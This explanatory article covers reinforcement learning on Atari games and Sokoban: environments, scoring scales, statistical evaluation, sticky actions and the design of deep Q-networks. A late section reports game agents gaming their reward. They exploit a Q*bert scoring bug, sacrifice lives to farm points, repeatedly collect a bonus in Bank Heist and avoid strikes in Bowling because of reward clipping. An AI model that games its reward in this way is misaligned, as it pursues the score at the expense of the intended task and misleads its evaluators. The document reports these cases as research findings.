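# Reinforcement learning on Atari games and Sokoban: methods, results and limits of generalisation

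## The two test games and the learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The program acts, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards, without a teacher showing it the right move. Games suit this research because they have built-in scores, need little computing power and can be restarted millions of times. Two kinds of game became standard tests: the video games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle from the early 1980s about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

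### Observation, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, the learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how the two interact in an Atari game. At each time step, the agent picks one of the legal actions. The emulator, a program that imitates the old console, carries out the action, which changes the game's internal state and may change the score. The agent then receives a new screen image (its observation) and a reward equal to the change in score. This repeats until the game ends, and one complete game is called an episode. The problem is hard in large part because a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

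A corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, can illustrate the vocabulary. The agent starts on square 1 and can step left or right; stepping left from square 0 leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching square 3, which ends the episode, and no reward for any other step.

A policy is the rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) distinguishes deterministic policies, which return one action, from stochastic ones, which return a probability for each action. In the corridor, always stepping right is a deterministic policy, and tossing a coin to pick a direction is a stochastic one.

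The return is the sum of future rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to square 3 receives rewards of 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it, which depends on the policy. Square 1 has a value of 0.9 for an agent that always steps right, but only about 0.52 for one that chooses its direction by tossing a coin, because that agent takes longer on average to reach the reward. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. For an agent that otherwise always steps right, stepping right from square 1 has a Q-value of 0.9. Stepping left first delays the reward by two steps, so its Q-value is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

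Under the best possible policy, the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next situation (averaged over the possible next situations if chance plays a part). This is the Bellman equation, and it lets an agent work out long-term consequences one step at a time. In temporal-difference learning, one of the methods Plaat covers, the agent moves its estimate for a situation towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the situation it landed in. Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at zero and each update covers half the distance to its target. The first successful walk raises the value of square 2 to 0.5 and leaves square 1 at zero. The second raises square 1 to 0.225, so the effect of the reward spreads back one square per walk.

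An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one. A common remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon), say 10%, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate.

So far the agent has learned only numbers attached to squares and actions, and has no record of where a step to the right leads. This is model-free learning. A model-based agent learns, or has from the start, a predictor of what the environment will do next, and can use it to try out actions before taking them. If the reward in the corridor moves to square 0, the model-free agent has to walk about until new numbers have replaced the old ones, while the model-based agent corrects the reward's location and recalculates. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) describe a similar advantage in *Imagination-Augmented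 Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but they also warn that a learned model contains errors, which compound as the agent predicts further ahead and make its plans too optimistic.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents Atari games as reinforcement learning problems with a common interface. The software, usually called ALE, is built on an open-source emulator. Each frame is an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, which gives 18 actions. The reward is normally the change in score since the previous frame. The console shows 60 frames a second, but the emulator can run about a hundred times faster.

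Agents usually choose an action only once every few frames. Bellemare and colleagues had their agents act on every fifth frame, or twelve times per second of play. Mnih and colleagues repeated each action for four frames because running the emulator forward takes far less computation than choosing an action, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same time. In *Space Invaders*, however, the blinking lasers were invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues used three frames for that game.

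A single screen also omits information, such as which way the ball is moving in *Pong*. Mnih and colleagues therefore define the agent's situation as the whole sequence of images and actions so far.

Bellemare and colleagues used many old commercial games to guard against what they call method overfitting. Researchers who test an algorithm on a handful of problems can end up tuning it to those problems, and the effort of adapting it to others goes unreported. The team wanted games varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems that matter, and made by an independent party, so that the experimenter's bias could not shape the test. Over 500 games existed for the console, all written to entertain people. The team also proposed tuning agents on some games and testing them on others. They tuned their own agents on five games, then ran them on 50 others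 drawn at random from a list of eligible titles.

Those first agents used hand-designed features. The simplest scheme cut the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. Other schemes added pairs of features, tried to detect moving objects, hashed similar screens together, or read the console's 1,024 bits of memory directly. The agent estimated each Q-value as a weighted sum of features and learned the weights with Sarsa, a standard model-free method. After 5,000 episodes of training per game, learning agents beat trivial policies, such as random play or holding one action throughout, in 40 of 55 games. In *Tennis* and two other games, the best policy was in effect to refuse to play to avoid losing points. Testing on unseen games was meant to expose methods that generalise poorly, such as the object detector, which did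 reasonably well on the five tuning games but badly on the unseen ones.

Much higher scores were possible than the learning agents achieved. ALE can save and restore the emulator's state, so a search program can use the emulator as a perfect model and simulate possible futures before choosing a move. On *Asterix*, the best learning agent averaged 987 points, while a tree search that took around 15 seconds per decision averaged 290,700.

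Mnih and colleagues later compared the early learners with a practised human on seven games. Five of them appear here, as average scores (for the human, the median after about two hours of play):

| Game | Random play | Sarsa, hand-designed features | Sarsa, plus a learned map of what the agent controls | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 368 |
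| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | −3 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 3,690 |

The agents learned something in every game, but not much in most. How they compare with humans also depends on which human is chosen. The complete beginner Bellemare and colleagues tested on *Seaquest* averaged 156, which their agents easily beat.

A rival approach, HyperNEAT, evolved a separate network for each game. It scored 52 on *Breakout* when a hand-built detector supplied the positions of objects, but only 4 when it worked from a map of screen colours. Each score comes from a single best episode. The emulator responded identically to the same moves, so a fixed sequence that exploited a flaw in the game would work every time. Mnih and colleagues doubted that such strategies would still work under small disturbances. Their own method, deep Q-learning, used no hand-designed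 features.

### Sokoban

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban, whose name means "warehouse keeper", in 1981. The player moves one square at a time around a walled room and must get every box onto a target. Under the rules given in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the player can push boxes but not pull them. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If the square beyond holds a wall or another box, neither the box nor the player moves.

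That last rule does most of the damage. Here is a small level, with `#` for wall, `@` for the player, `$` for a box and `.` for a target:

```
#######
#     #
# @$ .#
#     #
#######
```

Moving right twice solves the level. If the player instead moves up, right and then down, the third move pushes the box into the bottom row, against the wall. The player can't push it back up, because that would require standing below it, where the wall is. The box can still move left and right, but the target is one row higher, so the level can no longer be solved. The game doesn't signal this, and the player can keep making legal moves until time runs out. Sokoban players call such a position a deadlock, and in a larger level the player may not notice it until long after the push that caused it.

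Sokoban is also hard in a formal sense. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into a Sokoban level. Culberson's proof arranges walls and boxes to imitate a computer with a finite memory tape, so that the level has a solution if and only if that computer halts and accepts its input. No known method solves every level in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

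The theorem concerns levels of unlimited size, so it does not show that the levels in the experiments are hard. Those levels have at most 64 usable squares and four boxes, which allows no more than about 38 million arrangements of boxes and player. A conventional program could search them all. The levels are still hard for a learning agent because it is not given the rules at the start and keeps encountering levels it has never seen.

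### The Boxoban levels and their reward

Most of those levels come from *boxoban levels*, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind released. Each level is a 10 × 10 block of text characters with four boxes and four targets. The outer edge is always wall, which leaves 8 × 8 squares for play.

Weber and colleagues created the generator. It carves corridors out of solid wall with a random walk, places the targets and player at random, and puts a box on every target. It then plays in reverse, pulling boxes away from their targets. Any position it reaches this way is solvable, since the player can push the boxes back along the same route. The generator gives higher scores to positions where the boxes have travelled far and the player has switched between them often.

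In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) sorted the generated levels into three groups by difficulty. The unfiltered group contains levels just as the generator produced them, with 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. For the medium group (450,000 for training and 50,000 for validation), they trained a small version of their DRC network, a recurrent image-processing network, until it solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, then kept only new levels that it failed in ten attempts. For the hard group, they trained a larger version on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels, then kept the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium set that it also failed in ten attempts. The hard levels are therefore hard for a particular neural network, but not necessarily for a person. The easier sets also contain some difficult levels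 because nobody filtered them out, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*.

An agent moving at random would almost never finish a level, so it would almost never receive a reward for finishing one. Weber and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards along the way. Pushing a box onto a target earns +1, and pushing it off again earns −1 so that the agent can't keep collecting points by moving one box on and off. Finishing the level earns +10. Each step carries a small penalty to encourage speed, and play stops after 120 steps.

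The size of that penalty varies between papers. Weber and colleagues set it at 0.1, as do Taufeeque and colleagues. Bush and colleagues use 0.01. Guez and colleagues also give 0.01 but describe their scheme as the one Weber and colleagues used, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The best agents of Weber and colleagues needed about 50 steps per level, which subtracts 5 points from a possible 14 at the higher rate and half a point at the lower. The discount also favours speed. With the γ of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues chose, the final 10 points are worth only about 2.2 when they are 50 steps away. Total reward is therefore a poor basis for comparing Sokoban papers, and the share of levels solved is a much better one.

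### What the two tests separate

An agent trained on *Breakout* is normally tested on *Breakout* too, with the same wall, colours and physics. It has to extract useful information from 33,600 pixels and react at the right moment, about fifteen times a second. Sokoban's visual input is much simpler. Taufeeque and colleagues draw each square as a single coloured pixel, while Bush and colleagues give the agent a list of what is on each square instead of an image. Nothing moves unless the player moves it. The difficulty is that the test levels are new and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

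The division is not strict. Bellemare and colleagues had already identified *Montezuma's Revenge* as an Atari game that seemed to need high-level planning. And an agent that solves unseen Sokoban levels cannot have memorised the solutions, but it might be relying on many good rules of thumb rather than planning ahead.

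## How Atari scores are measured and what "human level" means

Atari games score on very different scales. A perfect game of *Pong* earns 21 points, while a middling game of *Asterix* earns several thousand, so an average of their raw scores would depend almost entirely on *Asterix*. Researchers therefore rescale each game's score before comparing or combining scores across games.

### The human-normalised score

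The usual scale puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Mnih and colleagues popularised this scale in 2015 with the deep Q-network (DQN), the successor to their 2013 agent, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the same formula. The raw scores appear again in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016). On *Breakout*, random play averaged 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. That gives

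(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 13.27, or 1,327%.

This figure means that DQN's lead over random play was thirteen times the human's lead, not that DQN was thirteen times as good as a person. The ratio depends heavily on how large the human's lead was. In *Video Pinball*, the human and random play both scored over 16,000 and were only about 1,040 points apart, so DQN's 42,684 points became roughly 2,540%. In *Double Dunk*, a basketball game in which the score is the difference between the two teams, the human lost by 15.5 points on average and random play by 18.6. Double DQN, the variant that van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, lost by 6.3, so its human-normalised score was 397% even though it was still losing.

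### One number for fifty games

Most papers then boil the percentages down to a single figure, and the choice of figure can decide which agent comes out ahead. Here are two invented agents, each with one score on each of eight games, sorted from worst to best:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (%) | 0, 10, 20, 120, 130, 140, 200, 2,000 | 70, 90, 95, 110, 120, 125, 150, 200 |
| Mean | 327.5 | 120 |
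| Median | 125 | 115 |
| Interquartile mean | 102.5 | 112.5 |
| Capped mean | 66.3 | 94.4 |
| Worst game | 0 | 70 |

Agent A scores higher on the mean and the median, and agent B does better on every other measure. A's mean comes almost entirely from one game, and without that game it would be 89. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted scores, so A could score zero on its three worst games and still have a median of 125.

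The interquartile mean pools the scores from every game and training run, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it because a single extreme score can't dominate it, while failures near the middle of the list still count. However, an agent that learned nothing on a fifth of the games could still do very well on it. The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100%, so an agent can raise it only by improving on games where it scores below the human. The same paper proposes a near-identical measure, the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from 100%.

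The measures also rank real agents differently. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model-based agent MuZero has a higher mean than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%) and a higher median, but a lower capped mean (90% against 100%). MuZero reached 27,469% on *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play on *Venture*. The *Venture* result is more useful for judging whether a method works across all the games.

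### How much of the score is luck

Training the same algorithm twice gives two different agents, because the network starts from random weights, the agent explores at random, and arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) isn't perfectly repeatable. Averaging over many runs would reduce the effect of this variation, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of about 50 games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. Papers typically use three to ten runs, and many report the result as a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

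To find out how much this matters, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a smaller test with 26 games and 100,000 decisions per game, just under two hours of play. They then repeatedly drew small sets from each algorithm's 100 runs, treated each set as a separate experiment, and computed its median. The medians varied widely. Some published figures were far from the long-run value, and for one pair of algorithms, DER and OTR, the larger sample suggested that the published order may be the wrong way round. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needs closer to 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that experimenters commonly assumed were enough. That is more than most research groups can run.

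Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval, calculated with a method called the stratified bootstrap. If an algorithm has five runs on each of 26 games, a computer draws five scores for each game, putting each one back before the next draw, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the resulting 130 scores, then repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In their checks, the method worked well with ten runs per game but gave ranges that were too narrow with three. When they applied it to the standard full-length test, several celebrated improvements looked much less certain. Munchausen-IQN, for example, had a better published median than a version of Rainbow (a well-known descendant of DQN), but the two intervals overlapped heavily.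 Such overlap means that the evidence for ranking two methods is thin, though it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

Confidence intervals can also mislead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of computing them from ten DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small test problem. Four of the intervals missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 samples. A method with weaker assumptions captured it, but such intervals stay very wide even with many runs. Pooling scores across games, as Agarwal and colleagues do, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Other papers have still adopted the practice. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports its Atari 100k mean with a stratified bootstrap interval.

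More runs don't make two papers' results comparable if the papers measure different things. Some researchers report an agent's average score at the end of training, while others report its best score during training, which is bound to be higher. CURL, one of the five algorithms, had apparently beaten DER, but CURL's score came from a procedure that took a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, DER finished far above CURL.

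### Memorised moves

In the original ALE, the same moves always produced the same result, so an agent could score well by replaying one good sequence without looking at the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that does this. It stores every sequence of moves it has tried in a tree, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

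To make games less predictable, the 2015 DQN evaluation began each test game with up to 30 "no-ops", actions that do nothing, so that the agent took over at a slightly different moment each time. Machado and colleagues consider this too weak. The no-ops make no difference in *Freeway*, and in every game the emulator is as predictable as before once play begins, so the Brute still does well.

Another approach starts the agent partway through a human's game. Van Hasselt and colleagues took 100 starting points per game from an expert's play. DQN's median was 93.5% with no-op starts and 47.5% with human starts. This drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because the time limit also differed, at 30 minutes for human starts and five for no-op starts.

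Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead, and built them into a new version of ALE. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. Most delays are tiny. The chance that a new action fails to get through for two frames running is about 6%, and the chance that it fails for all four frames of a typical step is 0.4%. For an agent that watches the screen, this is a small nuisance. For a memorised sequence it is fatal, because after the first slip the remaining moves no longer fit the game. The average scores after 50 million frames of training were:

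| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* without sticky actions, but its scores collapsed on every game when they were added, while DQN's barely changed. Sticky actions also lowered the scores of a Sarsa agent with hand-designed features, by 18% on *Asterix* and 19% on *Space Invaders*. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning experiments, has sticky actions on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered scores, but Rainbow still outscored DQN.

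Simpler kinds of randomness have worse side effects. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also prevent memorisation, but in *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, a single random hop can send the player over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can avoid this by switching to "do nothing" before it lands near the edge.

### Who the human was

The 100% mark on most games is the average score of one professional games tester whom DeepMind employed for the 2015 paper. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 scored episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off.

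The usual human baseline is a fair measure of a competent person who has just picked up a game, but it is far below how well people can play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%. Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, had a median of about 200%, which many papers would have called superhuman.

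When Toromanoff and colleagues redefined 100% as the world record, Rainbow's published scores gave a median of 4.2%. The median fell to 2.6% when they retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and Machado and colleagues' other recommendations. It rose to 2.8% when they also removed the 30-minute limit on each game, and Rainbow then beat the record on three games. Their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, reached a median of 3.1% and beat the record on four.

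Those medians understate the effect of the time limit. In easy games such as *Atlantis* the agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Several strong agents had nearly identical *Atlantis* scores because they had all reached the time limit. The world records came from several hours of play.

Toromanoff and colleagues show convincingly that "superhuman" was the wrong word. However, their own scale is biased against the agent, because it compares the agent's average over 100 consecutive games with a world record, which is the best game anyone has registered. They also trained the agent only once on most games, for lack of computing power, and five times on 14 games. Neither the bias nor the small number of runs comes close to explaining a gap between 3% and 100%.

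*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds a second requirement, that a superhuman agent should learn as efficiently as people do. The standard 200 million training frames amount to about 38 days of continuous play, while the human tester had two hours.

Badia and colleagues accept that the old reference may underestimate people, but defend it as a marker of "reasonable performance". A low threshold is useful for this because an agent that can't reach it has usually failed to learn the game at all. The tester's scores also stay fixed, so readers can compare this year's results with those from 2015. Changing the reference score for a game multiplies every agent's percentage on that game by the same factor, so their ranking on it stays the same. But rankings by average across games can change, because each game then carries a different weight.

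A fixed mark still means different things in different games. In *Skiing*, the tester's score was 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score, so even a perfect agent could reach only 108%. In *Video Pinball*, DQN passed 2,500%. "Above human level on 50 games" is best read as "better on 50 games than one tester after two hours' practice", which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than the phrase suggests.

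### High scores for the wrong play

All of these measures rest on the assumption that a higher score means better play. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari players by evolution instead of reinforcement learning and found out how this assumption can fail. In each round they made 798 copies of a neural network, added random noise to each copy's weights, let each copy play a game, and moved the network's weights towards those of the 50 best copies.

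In *Q\*bert* the player is supposed to change the colour of every cube in the pyramid and move on to the next round. One evolved network completed the first round and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second round. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose by close to a million points before time ran out. The network had found a bug in the game, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why it worked.

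On the usual scale, a million points is about 7,500%. But the network triggered the bug only some of the time, and it scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their no-op starts. Its average was still 263,242, nearly twenty times the human tester's 13,455. Judged by that average, the network would have seemed to have mastered the game, although its median score was low.

Another evolved network found a trick that didn't rely on a bug. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life to replace the one just lost. The network kept repeating this instead of finishing the level.

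Agents trained by reinforcement learning do similar things. In *Bank Heist*, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent learned to spend its games collecting the same bonus, which reappeared whenever the agent changed level. In *Bowling*, the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because training clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, a common shortcut. A run of ten strikes earns a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1.

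Good play can produce a bad score, too. When a player in *Asterix* reaches a million points, the counter rolls over and the emulator sends a reward of minus one million. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's scores rise to a million and then apparently collapse to random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent that never reached the rollover could have been reported with a higher score.

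## Deep Q-learning from screen images

The learning agents of 2012 relied on hand-designed features. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues replaced those features with a neural network that takes in the screen image and learns from the score which patterns matter. They called it the deep Q-network, or DQN, and published a larger version in *Nature* in 2015.

A table with one Q-value per square and action was enough for the four-square corridor, but Atari games have too many states for a table. Machado (2025), in *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, a university lecture course, puts the number of distinct states in *Breakout* at between a billion and a hundred billion. Storing 32 bits for each could take 400 gigabytes, and the agent would still learn nothing about a state until it visited it. A network has far fewer weights (adjustable numbers) than the table would have entries, and it uses the same weights for every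 state, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to others that look similar. This sharing makes the problem manageable, but it is also one reason why training can go wrong.

### From screen to joystick

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The 2013 program converts the emulator's colour image of the game to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 × 84 and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It crops the image only because the image-processing code needed square inputs. The 2015 version rescales the whole image to 84 × 84 instead.

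Dropping the colours makes the task harder. Many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so earlier agents that treated the 128 colours separately were given something close to a map of the objects. DQN has to learn to detect objects from shades of grey.

Some objects also flicker because the console draws them only in every other frame. Combining two adjacent frames by keeping the higher value of each pixel partly fixes this (Parr, 2025, *DQN and Atari Games*, lecture slides).

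A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacks the four most recent processed images into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. The change in the ball's position between images gives its direction and speed. The program sees only every fourth frame, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second. This is long enough to show how a ball is moving, but the input doesn't include objects that left the screen a second earlier.

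The input then passes through convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The program slides each filter across the image and at every position multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. Because the same filter covers the whole image, a network that has learned to detect a ball in one corner can also detect it elsewhere. The layer replaces negative sums with zero and passes the results to the next layer, which can detect combinations of these patterns.

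The 2015 network has these layers:

| Layer | What it does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four stacked greyscale images | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moved 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moved 2 positions at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moved 1 position at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Hidden layer | Combines all 3,136 numbers from the layer before | 512 |
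| Output | One Q-value per action | 4 to 18 |

The network has about 1.7 million weights, and roughly 95% of them connect the third convolutional layer to the hidden layer. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a hidden layer of 256 units.

DQN's output layer produces the Q-values of all the actions in one pass through the network. Some earlier designs took the action as part of the input and returned a single Q-value, so choosing among 18 actions meant running the network 18 times.

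In *Breakout*, which has four useful actions, the network might assign Q-values of 4.1 to doing nothing, 4.0 to pressing the button, 3.2 to moving left and 4.6 to moving right. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, the agent would then move right 92.5% of the time. It would do so 90% of the time because that action has the highest Q-value, and another 2.5% by random choice. At the start of training ε is 1, so every move is random. ε falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million steps (frames in the 2013 paper) and stays there. During testing it is 0.05.

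### The training target

Nobody tells the network what the right Q-values are. The training signal comes from the Bellman equation, which holds for the true Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q\*:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is any action available there. E is the average over random outcomes. If the network's Q-values were exactly right, the two sides would be equal. Any gap between them is an error that training can reduce.

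After a single step the agent knows s, a, r and s′. The program can therefore use this one outcome in place of the average, and the network's own estimates in place of the unknown true values. That gives the target:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

If the episode ended with this step, no future reward remains and y is just r.

Suppose the ball hits a brick and earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the highest Q-value the network gives for the next situation is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network estimated 5.20 for the action taken, the error is 0.75. The program changes each weight slightly, in proportion to this error and to how strongly that weight affects the estimate. The estimate rises only a little towards 5.95, because the same weights also produce the estimates for every other situation.

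Only the chosen action has a target, because there is no evidence about what the other three would have led to. Their Q-values still shift slightly, since they depend on the same hidden layers.

The target uses the highest next Q-value even if the agent's next move is random. The agent therefore learns about the greedy policy while following a more exploratory one, which is called off-policy learning. The method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, with a neural network in place of a table of Q-values.

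With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (about seven seconds of play) counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01%.

### Why the values can run away

In Q-learning, the network supplies part of its own training target, so changing the weights also changes the target, whereas in supervised learning, such as training on labelled photographs, the correct answers are fixed before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, identifies this changing target as the underlying problem and explains that methods of this kind typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

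The danger comes from combining function approximation, in which situations share weights, with bootstrapping, in which the learner builds targets from its own estimates, and off-policy learning. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two situations and a single weight, w. The estimated value of the first situation is w and that of the second is 2w. The first leads to the second and no reward ever arrives, so both true values are zero and the correct weight is 0.

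Suppose w starts at 1 and the program updates only the first situation. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above the estimate of 1, so the program raises w. This also raises the estimated value of the second situation, and therefore the next target. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the target, w grows by 9.8% every time and passes 11,000 after a hundred updates. An agent that learned from situations as often as they occurred under its policy would update the second one several times for each update of the first, and those corrections, which off-policy learning can leave out, would bring w back to zero.

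*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an older example of the same kind, Baird's counterexample, which also involves no neural network. The problem can therefore occur without deep networks, but they made it harder to analyse. In 1992 the program TD-Gammon used a small network and a related method to learn backgammon, reaching roughly the level of the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in other games often produced bad policies or weights that grew without limit. According to Parr, most researchers went back to weighted sums of hand-designed features for about twenty years.

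Consecutive screens in an Atari game are nearly identical, so an agent that learns from each step as it happens sees almost the same example repeatedly. The agent's behaviour also determines what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues point out that if an agent's best action is currently to move left, most of its new examples will come from the left-hand side of the screen. If its best action changes to moving right, most will come from the right-hand side. This feedback can leave the network stuck with a poor policy or make it swing between extremes.

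### Experience replay

DQN's first remedy is experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had proposed for reinforcement learning two decades earlier. After each step, the program stores the situation, action, reward and next situation in a memory that holds the latest million steps. To train the network, it draws 32 records at random and uses them together to update the weights.

A million steps is about 18 hours of play at normal speed, so a batch might combine a recent step with one from many hours earlier. The 32 examples are mostly unrelated, and they come from many past versions of the policy, so a sudden change in behaviour affects only a small share of the training data. The agent also learns more from each experience. The 2015 version trains on one batch every four steps, so it uses each record about eight times on average before discarding it.

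Replay makes learning more off-policy, because the stored records come from old versions of the policy, and this strengthens one part of the deadly triad. Plaat calls this "curious", and theory alone would not have predicted how well replay works. The program may also not train on what has just happened until much later, and results are very sensitive to the size of the memory, as Machado points out. Replay also gives rare, informative steps no priority over routine ones, a weakness that Mnih and colleagues recognised and later methods addressed.

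### The target network

In the 2013 version, the network being trained also supplied the target. In the earlier *Breakout* example, the screens before and after a step look very similar, so an update that raises the estimate for the first probably raises the estimates for the second too. If the best next Q-value rises from 5 to 5.1, the target rises from 5.95 to 6.05, so the target moves further up as the estimate is raised towards it.

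The 2015 version keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, whose only job is to supply the next Q-values:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The symbol θ⁻ stands for the copy's weights. The program keeps them fixed for 10,000 steps, then replaces them with the main network's current weights. Between replacements, the target for this record stays at 5.95 however much the main network changes, so the task resembles ordinary supervised learning. The disadvantage is that the agent always learns from slightly outdated estimates.

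With a target network, the values in the two-situation example still grow without limit, only more slowly. While the copy's w is fixed at 1, the main network's w can rise no higher than 1.98. The next copy raises that maximum to 3.92, and each later copy raises it again.

To see how often this happens in real games, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. When no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, the return can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so any Q-value above 100 must be an overestimate. With experience replay but no target network, 61% of runs of standard Q-learning produced such values at some point. Variants that took their Q-values for the next state from a target network were the most stable.

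Yet the values did not grow without limit in any of the runs. They often exceeded a million and then returned to plausible levels. Larger networks were less stable, although the team had expected their extra flexibility to help. The runs lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, so they are better evidence of how learning starts than of where it ends up. Still, they suggest that the deadly triad in Atari games usually disrupts learning for a long time but does not make it fail completely.

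In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) developed a form of deep Q-learning that is stable without a target network, although they tested it on simulated movement tasks rather than Atari.

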